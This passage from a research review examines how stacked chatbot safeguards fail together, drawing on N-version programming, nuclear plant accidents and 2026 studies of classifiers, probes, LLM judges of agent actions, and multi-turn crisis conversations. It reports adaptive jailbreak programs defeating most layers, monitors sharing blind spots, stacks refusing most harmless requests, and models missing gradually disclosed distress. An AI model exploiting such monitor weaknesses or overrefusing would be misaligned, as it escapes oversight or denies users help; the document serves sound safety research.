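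Most of the reply is convincing. The 27 programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, though Knight and Leveson concede that the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for their difficulty. The UCLA study that the critics relied on most had a longer specification (64 pages versus six), but much of the extra text prescribed which algorithms to use, which left the programmers less room to differ.

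That study had also never tested for independence. It counted identical faults and found few, but different faults can also cause joint failures. In many of the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's programs, the same unusual input triggered faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the code. The same could easily happen in a chatbot. A classifier might miss a conversation because it reads one message at a time, and the model might miss it because an hour of friendly talk has weakened its trained behaviour. An engineer comparing the two weaknesses on paper could conclude that they were unrelated, even though the same conversation triggers both.

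The critics could be right that a more disciplined process would produce fewer joint failures. Knight and Leveson said that testing this would require a controlled experiment, which nobody had done. They limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they never said that N-version programming was useless. By their figures, taking the majority answer of three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004.

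### Later experiments

*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports a larger study, sponsored by NASA. Sixty programmers at four universities wrote twenty versions of a navigation program that estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. The versions again failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and this time one of Knight and Leveson's critics was on the team. Voting still reduced failures. According to the 1990 reply, the average failure rate was 0.006 for single versions and 0.0002 for groups of three.

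In 2002, 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote the same navigation program from a corrected specification. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, tested the programs on 100,000 random inputs, and 30 of the 34 never failed. Two versions failed together on 57 inputs. About 63 would be expected if the versions failed independently, so there was no overall excess of joint failures. This is the best evidence for the critics' view, although it rests on only four faulty programs. Cai and colleagues attribute the result to the stable specification, better training and a cleaner procedure.

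However, their estimate that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one is too high, partly because they count each joint failure against only one group of three. The two versions that failed belong to 32 such groups. A direct count from their data gives an improvement of about 460 times for majority voting, which is still large.

Some mistakes still reappeared in Hong Kong. Eleven of the NASA teams had forgotten to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, and four of the Hong Kong teams made the same mistake 17 years later. In both studies, the display was the part of the program most prone to shared faults, even though it was one of the easiest. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers gave it less attention. Shared difficulty is therefore only part of the explanation for shared faults, since people can also neglect the same things.

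Programming contests provided much larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) drew on more than 2.5 million programs submitted to an online judge from around the world. Pairing two reliable programs reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. If each program fails on one in 10,000 inputs, independent failures would give a factor of 10,000. Unreliable programs failed almost independently, which fits the earlier point that correlation reduces protection most when the layers are good.

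*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 89,402 programs written for 60 problems. Using two different programming languages, a superficial kind of variety, brought only a small further benefit.

### Repeating the experiment with AI programmers

The programmers in these studies were people, but a chatbot's layers are mostly language models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with AI systems that write code. It combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200-case screening. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if they failed independently.

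The worst shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Among programs that failed at least once, 158 pairs came from different agent systems, and in 87 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Buying layers from different vendors therefore doesn't guarantee that they will fail on different cases.

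Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. But one very poor program accounted for 56 per cent of all the failures, so outvoting it produced much of the improvement. Voting couldn't help when two of the three programs had the same fault.

Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one improved reliability more than pairing two of the same kind. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) compared contest entries that people wrote before language models were common with programs written by 14 models. On one problem, for programs that failed on about one in 100,000 inputs, pairing two human programs improved reliability by a factor of 212 over a single program, pairing two AI programs by a factor of 119, and pairing one of each by a factor of 407.

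On another problem, some of the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is notable because Littlewood and colleagues had suspected that such negative correlation might be only a mathematical curiosity. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, because at such low failure rates a single remaining type of fault can dominate them. Still, the study gives some support for keeping human reviewers among a chatbot's safeguards, as long as they can see some of the conversations that the classifiers failed to flag.

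### A fire and a flood

Engineers had hoped that redundant software would fail independently because redundancy had worked well in hardware. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain why independence is a reasonable assumption for hardware. Physical parts fail by wearing out or breaking, and they are unlikely to fail at the same moment if they have separate casings and power supplies and are shielded from their surroundings. Nuclear power stations have a lot of duplicated equipment of this kind, and two accidents show how it can fail together when the separation is incomplete.

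On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were sealing the gaps where electrical cables passed through a wall. They used a candle to look for air leaks, and the flame set fire to the foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. The plant had several emergency systems for cooling the reactor core, but many of their cables ran close together, so the fire disabled all of the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Its operators used pumps meant for other purposes to keep the core covered with water, and the core was not damaged. Testing each emergency system separately the day before would have given no reason to doubt them, because the weakness lay in the cable routes. Designers had chosen those routes years earlier, which makes them a clear example of what Reason called a latent condition.

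On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The emergency diesel generators started as intended, but less than an hour later a tsunami came over the sea defences and flooded the site. Most of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear were in basements, and the water disabled them together. Batteries at some of the reactors failed too. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

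Backups that differ in design and location can still fail from a shared cause, as some did at Fukushima. Most of the generators relied on seawater for cooling, but a few were air-cooled and stood in other buildings. One of these kept running and supplied the two reactors at the site that came through safely. Two more survived the flood undamaged but were useless because the basement panels that should have distributed their power were under water. Similarly, a human reviewer who sees only what a classifier has flagged cannot catch what the classifier misses.

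Disasters like these are rare, but smaller common-cause failures appear regularly in plant records. Nuclear risk analysts summarise them with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from shared causes. Estimates in American risk studies typically range from a few per cent to about 20 per cent, depending on the type of pump, valve or generator, with 10 per cent as a common default. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, a beta factor of 10 per cent makes the chance of losing both about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in a million if their failures were independent.

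### From programs and power stations to chatbots

The nuclear percentages themselves can't be applied to chatbots. They describe duplicated machinery, and much of its failure comes from chance wear, which keeps the shared portion small. Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and it fails whenever an input reaches one. A language model is more like software in this respect than like a diesel generator, since its weaknesses are largely settled when training ends. A second identical pump adds a lot of protection, but a second copy of the same classifier adds none because it gives each message the same score as the first. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one that misreads a conversation might do better on a second attempt, but the conversation will still be hard for it.

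The software experiments are the better comparison, though chatbots differ in ways that mostly make joint failure more likely. The students shared little beyond the requirements and perhaps some textbooks, whereas a chatbot's layers may share a base model, training data and a written definition of harm. The improvement in Hong Kong after the specification was corrected suggests that a good shared definition is worth having. But flaws in a shared definition are hard to detect, because testers usually apply it too. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their reference program could conceivably have shared a fault with all 27 versions, and nobody would have noticed. If a company's policy counts only explicit statements about suicide as a risk, its classifier, its model and the people who label its test conversations could all overlook "everyone would be fine without me", and the test would record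 no miss.

The inputs also differ. Knight and Leveson drew theirs from a profile that Boeing engineers considered realistic, and the radar echoes didn't depend on the program's earlier decisions. Nobody has a comparable profile of people in crisis, and one would soon be out of date as users and models changed. A chatbot's replies also influence what the user writes next. If the model responds warmly to a veiled remark but misses its meaning, the user may continue in the same veiled way, which makes the conversation harder for every layer to handle.

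Joint failures are easier to measure in chatbot safeguards than in flight software, because chatbot layers miss far more often. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a flight program that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance that a majority fails during an hour's flight is about 1 in 100 million. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything up to about 1 in 100, and measuring it would take an impractical amount of testing. For a chatbot, a joint miss rate of 3 per cent would produce about 30 misses in a thousand dangerous conversations, so a company that has a realistic set of such conversations can measure the rate directly.

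## Measurements of stacked language-model safeguards

In 2026 two studies ran several language-model safeguards on the same cases and counted how often the safeguards failed together. One tested safeguards around a chatbot, and the other tested checks on the actions of an AI agent, a model that can run commands on a computer. Neither study used long dialogues or conversations with people in crisis, and neither does the wider research on whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. The systems studied in all this work are much more like a chatbot's safeguards than flight software is, but applying the results to a user in distress still involves some guesswork.

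### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and tried to make it comply with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The safeguards worked in quite different ways:

- A classifier, itself a language model, rated the request and the reply.
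- Two statistical filters looked for improbable or odd-looking text.
- Two probes tried to recognise harmful requests from the activity inside the chatbot's own network, one reading it about halfway through and one nearer the start.
- An extra instruction primed the model to refuse.
- An aggregator ran several altered copies of each request and returned a reply from the majority.

The attacks came from a program that searched for a working version of each request and adapted to the safeguard it faced. Alotaibi and colleagues ran every search three times, and other language models graded the replies. With no safeguard, 74 per cent of attempts succeeded. The classifier alone cut the success rate to 3 per cent, and the aggregator alone cut it to 65 per cent. Each of the other five safeguards left the success rate between 72 and 75 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from using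 no safeguard.

These figures depend on the attack as much as on the safeguards. One of the statistical filters stopped none of these attempts, though it stopped every attempt of a different kind. The halfway probe caught 89 of the 100 requests in their plain form but none after the attack program had altered them. A company that tested only plain requests would therefore have thought the probe nearly as good as the classifier, which caught 98. But a second attack program got 19 per cent of its requests past the classifier, with about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first.

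### Whether the safeguards fail on the same requests

"Failing together" can mean several things, and Alotaibi and colleagues measured three of them.

| Quantity | How they measured it | Main result on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Same topics vulnerable | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed | φ of 0.49 to 0.65 between pairs that exclude the classifier |
| Same prompt missed | Give every safeguard the same 800 finished prompts | Four of the seven changed almost nothing |
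| Whole stack defeated | Attack the assembled safeguards | 57% success against six layers, 2% with the classifier added |

A φ of 0.49 to 0.65 could arise even if the safeguards shared no serious weaknesses. As a control, Alotaibi and colleagues also attacked the unprotected model three times and compared those runs with each other, as if each run were a safeguard. The runs agreed at an average φ of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get the model to answer than others, and the program succeeds on the same ones each time.

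No pair of safeguards clearly exceeded the control. The two probes, which read the same network and learned from the same data, scored highest, at 0.646. That is 0.026 above the control, but the three control estimates were spread over 0.094. The safeguards were not independent, because they failed on the same requests far more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. But the experiment gives no reason to attribute this to anything they have in common.

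The control matters because an earlier version of the study lacked it and reported φ between 0.30 and 0.75, figures that Yang cites. Alotaibi and colleagues have since acknowledged that separate searches in an earlier version shared random numbers. As a result, two safeguards that did nothing could face an identical attack and appear to fail together.

They also estimated how much of the association comes from shared difficulty. When they adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ among the safeguards other than the classifier fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71 per cent. This is close to what one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory. The drop was smaller with the second attack program, at 48 per cent, and on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily, at 34 per cent.

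How to fix a stack depends on why every safeguard in it missed a request. If the safeguards shared a flaw, replacing one of them might be enough. But if some requests are hard for safeguards in general, the replacement has to be one that catches those particular requests easily.

In pairs that include the classifier, φ would be low even if the other safeguard missed every request that the classifier missed, because the classifier missed only 3 per cent of requests and the other safeguards missed most requests. The measured values of 0.01 to 0.11 therefore do not show that the failures are nearly independent. For the classifier and the stronger of the two statistical filters, the highest possible φ is about 0.11, which is also the measured value, so the filter caught essentially none of the requests that the classifier missed.

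### Whether they miss the same prompt

The comparison above used a separate search against each safeguard, but in a working chatbot all the layers receive the same message. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore collected the 800 final prompts from one round of searches and tested each on every safeguard.

One filter and one probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so the model's own reply came through unchanged every time. Their φ with each other was therefore exactly 1, a value that would normally mean that two layers share every weakness. Two more safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, and the classifier blocked 786. Without the unprotected model as a comparison, an engineer could have concluded that the four safeguards that blocked few or no prompts shared a weakness.

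A safeguard can also block many prompts but barely change the results. On Llama-2, the halfway probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, yet the results were almost the same as with no safeguard (a φ of 0.965 between the two), because the model would have refused nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a stack's refusals came from the classifier in front and how many from the model behind it. In one realistic setting, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 of 100 harmful prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44, so the classifier's share of the refusals was 41 to 45 per cent. When the harmful content arrived in a format the classifier could not read, its share fell to zero. The stack still looked safe, since in one such test 91 of 100 replies counted as refusals, all from the model. The 99 per cent in the title came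 from an evaluation that gave the classifier information no deployed classifier would have.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the evaluator can calculate this split from counts it already has, because a blocked prompt never reaches the model. A chatbot company could do the same with crisis conversations. If the model produces nearly all the good outcomes, the classifier contributes little, and the company would want to know that before an update weakens the model's trained behaviour.

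### The assembled stack

Without the classifier, the six remaining safeguards together let 57 per cent of attacks succeed. The aggregator, the best of the six, let 65 per cent through alone, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points. Alotaibi and colleagues also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. With the classifier included, the full stack failed in 7 of 300 attempts and the classifier alone in 9, a difference that could easily be chance.

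The separate tests predicted that 47 per cent of requests would get through all six layers, the share on which all six had failed when attacked one at a time. That figure already allows for overlap between the layers' failures, but it was still 10 points too low. On Llama-2, the same method predicted 1.3 per cent, but the assembled stack let through 6.3 per cent, slightly more than the best single safeguard did alone.

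Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to safeguards interfering with each other when combined. Luck in the search probably also explains a good part of it. If two attack runs on the unprotected model each succeed on 74 per cent of requests, with the φ of 0.62 from the control, the joint-miss formula implies that both succeed on about 67 per cent. Treating those runs as tests of two safeguards would therefore predict a 7-point improvement even though no safeguard had been added. For three of the four pairs, the formula predicted 65 to 67 per cent, but the assembled pairs let through 72 to 76 per cent, about what one would expect if neither safeguard had any effect.

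Whichever explanation is right, the advice is to test the assembled stack. A chatbot's replies also vary by chance, so a company that ran each layer once on a set of crisis conversations and counted those that every layer missed would be prone to overestimate the stack's safety in the same way.

### What the stack costs harmless users

Alotaibi and colleagues also gave the stack 100 harmless requests, written as counterparts to the harmful ones. They counted refusals by either a safeguard or the model, because the user is turned away in both cases.

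| | Harmful attempts that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Using all seven layers instead of the classifier alone more than triples the refusals of harmless requests without measurably improving safety. Without the classifier, the six weaker safeguards together refuse four out of five harmless requests and let more than half of the attacks through.

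Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how many harmless requests the full stack would refuse. Tested one at a time, the safeguards refused 60 of the 100 harmless requests between them. If their refusals had been independent, the total would have been 81. The refusals therefore overlapped, which in theory should reduce the number of harmless requests refused. The full stack refused 83, including all 60 that individual safeguards had refused and 23 that none of them had. Two of the safeguards change how the model writes its reply, and together they produced refusals that neither had produced alone. On 400 further harmless requests from a benchmark designed to detect over-refusal, the stack refused 398.

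Few products would survive refusal rates this high, but the rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. At the same setting, the halfway probe blocked about 2 per cent of general instructions but 26 per cent of the benchmark's harmless requests. Over-refusal is concentrated on harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, which would probably include those from a student writing about suicide prevention or someone worried about a friend. A crisis stack can reduce the harm by adding a helpline number to its answer instead of refusing, unless any single layer can block the reply on its own.

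The study was also limited to single messages, two 7-billion-parameter models far weaker than those behind today's chatbots, and attack programs that behave unlike any distressed user. The automated graders were somewhat lenient. A human checked 618 of the replies, mostly ones the graders had difficulty with, and labeled 494 harmful, compared with the graders' 402. Using the human's labels didn't change the conclusions about φ.

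Correlation between safeguards' failures can be measured only where the safeguards fail reasonably often. The classifier missed about 3% of requests, too few to show much about which other layers share its misses. A company with good layers would need thousands of dangerous test conversations to learn how often their rare failures coincide, and it would need more as the layers improved.

### Rules and language models checking an agent's actions

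Yang studied a different kind of stack, which decides whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of them labeled for blocking. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in the text of the action. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results apply to an ordinary mixture of cases.

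Two of the judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action in about 1.1 per cent of cases, or about six actions, but this happened in 5.2 per cent, or 29 actions. The rule layer was slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4 per cent. However, the rule layer and one of those judges both missed only 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Someone choosing layers by their individual scores would have picked the two judges and let through four times as many dangerous actions as with the rule layer and that judge.

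Yang compares the stacks by the equivalent number of independent layers, which came to 1.2 in the example of plain and gradual conversations, and calls these multiplication-equivalent layers. When the layers differ in quality, the formula uses the geometric mean of their miss rates, g (for two layers, the square root of their product):

n = ln J / ln g

J is again the joint miss rate. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.3, and for the rule layer and the judge it is 2.1. The value of n is lowest when the layers' misses overlap completely. This minimum is 1 if the layers are equally good and somewhat higher if they are not, so each pair's n has to be compared with that pair's own minimum. For most of Yang's pairs, the minimum was below 1.2.

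| Stack | Multiplication-equivalent layers | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.2–1.4 | 2 |
| Three judges from one company | 1.5 | 3 |
| Four judges | 1.7 | 4 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.9–2.1 | 2 |

Four language models together were less effective than one language model combined with a list of patterns. The four models let through 19 of the 560 dangerous actions, and adding the list reduced that to two.

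Improving a layer did not necessarily improve the stack. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule layer, which lowered that layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. The pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, because the judges already caught almost all of the cases it was good at. The same thing happened in the earlier worked example, where better training on plain conversations barely moved the joint miss rate. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions by itself, but it caught a few that the judges had missed.

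### How far the result for rules can be trusted

The rules did well partly because most of the test actions were of a kind they covered. They missed about 6 per cent of the actions in two of the three sets, but 46 of 87, or 53 per cent, in the third, which came from an unfamiliar domain, mostly cloud services and software infrastructure. A layer that fails this often can be of little use even if it fails independently of the other layer.

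Yang acknowledges not having established that rules and judges are independent. The measured φ between them was close to zero, but the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a moderate association, and the tests planned in advance to demonstrate independence failed. Every layer missed most of the cases in a set of risky commands from another research team, and on that set, pairs of a rule layer and a judge were about midway between independence and complete overlap. It is also unclear how much shared difficulty contributed to the overlap between judges, with estimates from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method.

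Another problem was how to count a verdict of "review", which hands the action to a human. The study had no human to receive it. One judge used this verdict on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Counted as catches, they gave that judge a miss rate of 1.4 per cent, the best of any layer. Counted as misses, they gave it 9.8 per cent, which is ordinary. The choice reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that passed on the most cases. (The joint rates of 5.2 and 1.3 per cent count a review as a catch, while the table counts it as a miss. The contrast between rules and judges holds either way.)

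The same mistake is easy to make with crisis safeguards, because several of their layers work by passing a conversation to someone else. A classifier that flags a message at three in the morning helps only if a reviewer reads the flag in time. A company that reports the share of dangerous conversations "flagged or blocked" may be counting conversations that were flagged when no one was on duty to review them.

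Layers can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Yang found that the provider had answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different model version from the one requested, usually with no sign except in the log. A newer release of another judge missed 95 dangerous actions, while the older one missed 21 but raised many more false alarms. Differences in how Yang ran the two tests may partly explain these results. The overlap between judges stayed about the same throughout.

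A chatbot's closest equivalent to Yang's rules is a list of keywords and phrases. Such a list may well fail on different messages than a language model does, because the rest of the conversation can't make it treat a dangerous phrase as harmless. But "everyone would be fine without me" contains no obvious keyword, and most of a gradual conversation may not either. Crisis conversations could easily resemble the unfamiliar domain, where the rules missed half.

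The statistical filters in Alotaibi and colleagues' stack were also very different from a language model, but they added no protection against the main attack. To help, a layer has to work differently from the others and be able to catch some of the cases they miss.

### Models from different makers

Buying a classifier from another developer may not give a company more varied layers. Yang tested a fifth judge, from DeepSeek. Paired with the other judges, it gave 1.3 multiplication-equivalent layers, about the same as two judges from one company.

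Larger studies outside safety had also found that models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

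This figure describes whether two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it isn't a joint miss rate. A layer that only decides whether a conversation is dangerous has one possible wrong answer for each conversation, so two such layers that both err will always agree. The result is relevant because it shows that models make similar mistakes, but φ has to come from other work.

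Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' mistakes overlap, correcting for accuracy because two very accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Across 130 models, more capable models still made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty didn't seem to explain the trend. They also found that language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If that carries over to chatbots, a classifier may be too generous to replies from a model similar to it.

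Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items in which they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had already labelled each item. The average φ between the models' errors was 0.39. For a panel of k judges with average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which gives 2.2 for the nine judges. At that level of correlation no panel, however large, can exceed 2.6.

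Effective votes describe a panel that decides by majority. A safety stack often needs only one layer to be correct, so the number of items that all nine judges got wrong is more informative. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while multiplying their error rates, which assumes independent errors, predicts fewer than one. By Yang's formula, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 layers.

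Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Alotaibi and colleagues' figure for Vicuna was much higher, at 71 per cent, but the two studies measured different shortfalls and defined difficulty differently. Kohli called an item hard if people disagreed about it, whereas Alotaibi and colleagues judged a request's difficulty by how often the unprotected model complied with it. Items that are hard for language models are evidently not always the ones that divide people. This is a problem for anyone building a test set of crisis conversations, because all the layers may miss a conversation that clinicians find perfectly clear.

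Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two replies was better. Each matched the reference answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60. At those rates, two of these models would both be wrong in about a fifth of cases.

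Mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing models from different companies. On the general questions, the correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 there and from 2.0 to 3.1 on the safety dataset. The mixed panel was also the most accurate on safety, at 71 per cent by majority vote, though the three leading models alone did slightly better on the general questions. Hossain and colleagues did not find out why the leading models share so many errors. The results still give a company some reason to keep a cheap older classifier in the stack after buying a better one.

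Models with different output formats can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with decision models, which work more like classifiers and return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, on material that included student essays and chatbot replies to health questions. When one decision model was confidently wrong, the language models made the same error 96 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if errors were independent. For another decision model, the figures were 87 and 48 per cent. Sending uncertain cases on to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. A chatbot that checks messages with a quick classifier and passes doubtful ones to a slower model has the same design.

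Some of these errors may come from the instructions. On most of the graded scales, the language models and one of the decision models gave lower marks than the human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed unwritten conventions. Every automatic judge read the same text and lacked the same information. Experienced crisis counsellors surely have such conventions too, and layers that work from a written policy will all miss whatever it leaves out.

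Training data is another likely source of shared weakness. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that, among nine safety classifiers, susceptibility to one error generally varied with their training data.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five models on searching computer records for signs of an intrusion and found that false alarms were rarely shared by a majority of them. The study suggests combining models to reduce false alarms, which makes sense if several have to agree before anyone acts. If any one layer can interrupt the user, however, false alarms that seldom coincide add up. The study did not compare misses, because a miss leaves nothing specific to compare. If crisis safeguards behaved like these five models on harmless messages and like Yang's judges on dangerous ones, each new layer would interrupt more people and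 catch few of the dangerous conversations that the others missed.

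## Simulated crisis conversations and the effect of gradual escalation

The studies of stacked safeguards above used single messages or single proposed actions, but a crisis often builds over many messages. Nobody appears to have tested a chatbot's separate layers on such conversations and counted how often they missed the same danger. The closest evidence comes from studies, nearly all from 2026, in which researchers simulated people in distress and recorded how chatbots replied as signs of danger accumulated.

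### How escalation could weaken each layer

Suppose a student spends an evening asking a chatbot for help with a message to a friend, a cheap dinner and an overdue essay. Along the way, the student mentions sleeping badly, having no appetite and no longer seeing anyone, and later writes, "Honestly, everyone would be fine without me." Each layer of safeguards could miss the danger for a different reason.

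| Layer | How gradual escalation could weaken it | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the input | No single message scores above the threshold | Follows from the design, if it reads one message at a time |
| System prompt | The instructions become a small part of a long text | Indirect: repeating the instructions restores much of the lost performance |
| Trained behaviour | The early signs are far back, and the model continues in the tone of its own earlier replies | Experiments show the weaker response; the role of earlier replies is inferred |
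| Classifier on the reply | The reply is kind and contains nothing forbidden | Shown for short dialogues, inferred for long ones |
| Account-level monitoring and human review | Nothing has been flagged, so nothing reaches them | Inferred |

The input classifier's weakness follows mostly from logic. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on industry practice, reports that all the companies it covers have at least filters that react to words or phrases in a single message.

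The weaknesses of the system prompt and the trained behaviour arise because a language model writes each reply by continuing the preceding text, including its own earlier replies. If it has been cheerfully helpful for an hour without asking about suicide, it is likely to continue that way. The system prompt also becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A 500-word prompt is half the text when the conversation reaches 500 words, and about 1 per cent when it reaches 50,000.

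### The same disclosures, all at once or spread out

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the cleanest test of gradual disclosure. The researchers worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. Each scenario had five worrying remarks, none meant to amount to a crisis on its own. A scripted user made everyday requests over 21 turns and either put all five remarks in the last message or put one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. Their answers hardly changed when the remarks were spread out.

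| Model | Met the standard, remarks all at once | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

When the remarks were spread out, GPT-5.5 still at least gently suggested support in 71 per cent of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted more than that. Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge the user's distress at all in 57 per cent of these conversations, compared with 1 per cent when the remarks came together.

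The models ran without a system prompt, so the drop reflects a weakness in trained behaviour, not a system prompt losing its influence. They also ran without classifiers, and the study doesn't show how much classifiers would narrow the gap in a finished product. The study may also somewhat overstate the gap because it scored only the reply to the last message. A model that had urged the user to see a doctor five turns earlier got no credit for it.

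Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, tested the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. They used eight scripts of five messages each, in which suicide risk rises from vague distress to an emergency, and presented every script in three ways:

- The chatbot saw only the newest message, as a message-level classifier would.
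- The chatbot saw all the user's messages so far in one fresh prompt, with an instruction to consider all of them.
- The conversation ran normally, with the chatbot's own replies in between.

Human raters judged whether the chatbot directed the user to suitable help in time. It did so in 10 of 24 cases when given only the newest message, in 21 when given the collected messages, and in 12 when the conversation ran normally. The difference between 10 and 12 could easily be chance, so on average the chatbots gained little from access to the whole conversation.

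The published significance tests also show how the misses overlapped. Of the 14 cases that the chatbots missed when they saw only the newest message, they missed 10 again in the normal conversation, but only two when they saw the collected messages. If misses in the newest-message and normal-conversation formats were independent, the chatbots would have missed about seven cases in both, rather than 10 (φ = 0.51). The comparison covers only 24 cases, with the same chatbot reading the same script in different formats, and some of the overlap comes from pooling stronger and weaker products. Still, it suggests that a model in the middle of a conversation can be a poor backup for a message-level classifier, even though it sees far more of the conversation. A separate layer that collects the user's messages and reads them afresh might be a much better backup.

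Such a layer would probably raise more false alarms. On scripts about severe distress without suicidal intent, the chatbots wrongly identified suicide risk in 22 per cent of replies when they saw the collected messages, 18 per cent in the normal conversation, and 12 per cent when they saw only the newest message.

ChatGPT was an exception, doing better in normal conversation than with the collected messages by one script out of eight, while Doubao did worse on seven. Differences between the studies may explain why this result doesn't match GPT-5.5's fall from 59 to 3 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, inside the finished product. Their scripts were also much shorter and ended in an emergency, whereas Peart and colleagues' scripts never stated a crisis. ChatGPT may handle rising danger well once the user states it but still miss danger that the user only hints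 at.

### Why the response weakens

Neither study shows that the model's own earlier replies cause the problem. Liu and colleagues' collected prompt left those replies out, but it also put the evidence in one place and included an instruction to use it. Any of these changes could explain the different result.

*TAF-MED* (2026) shows that a safe first reply does not guarantee safe later ones. It tested models on users who said they intended to treat themselves for a medical problem. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26 per cent on the first turn to 63 per cent on the second, then fell to 53 per cent on the third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61 per cent later turned unsafe. Here too, the user's follow-up messages alone could have caused the change, without any influence from the model's earlier replies.

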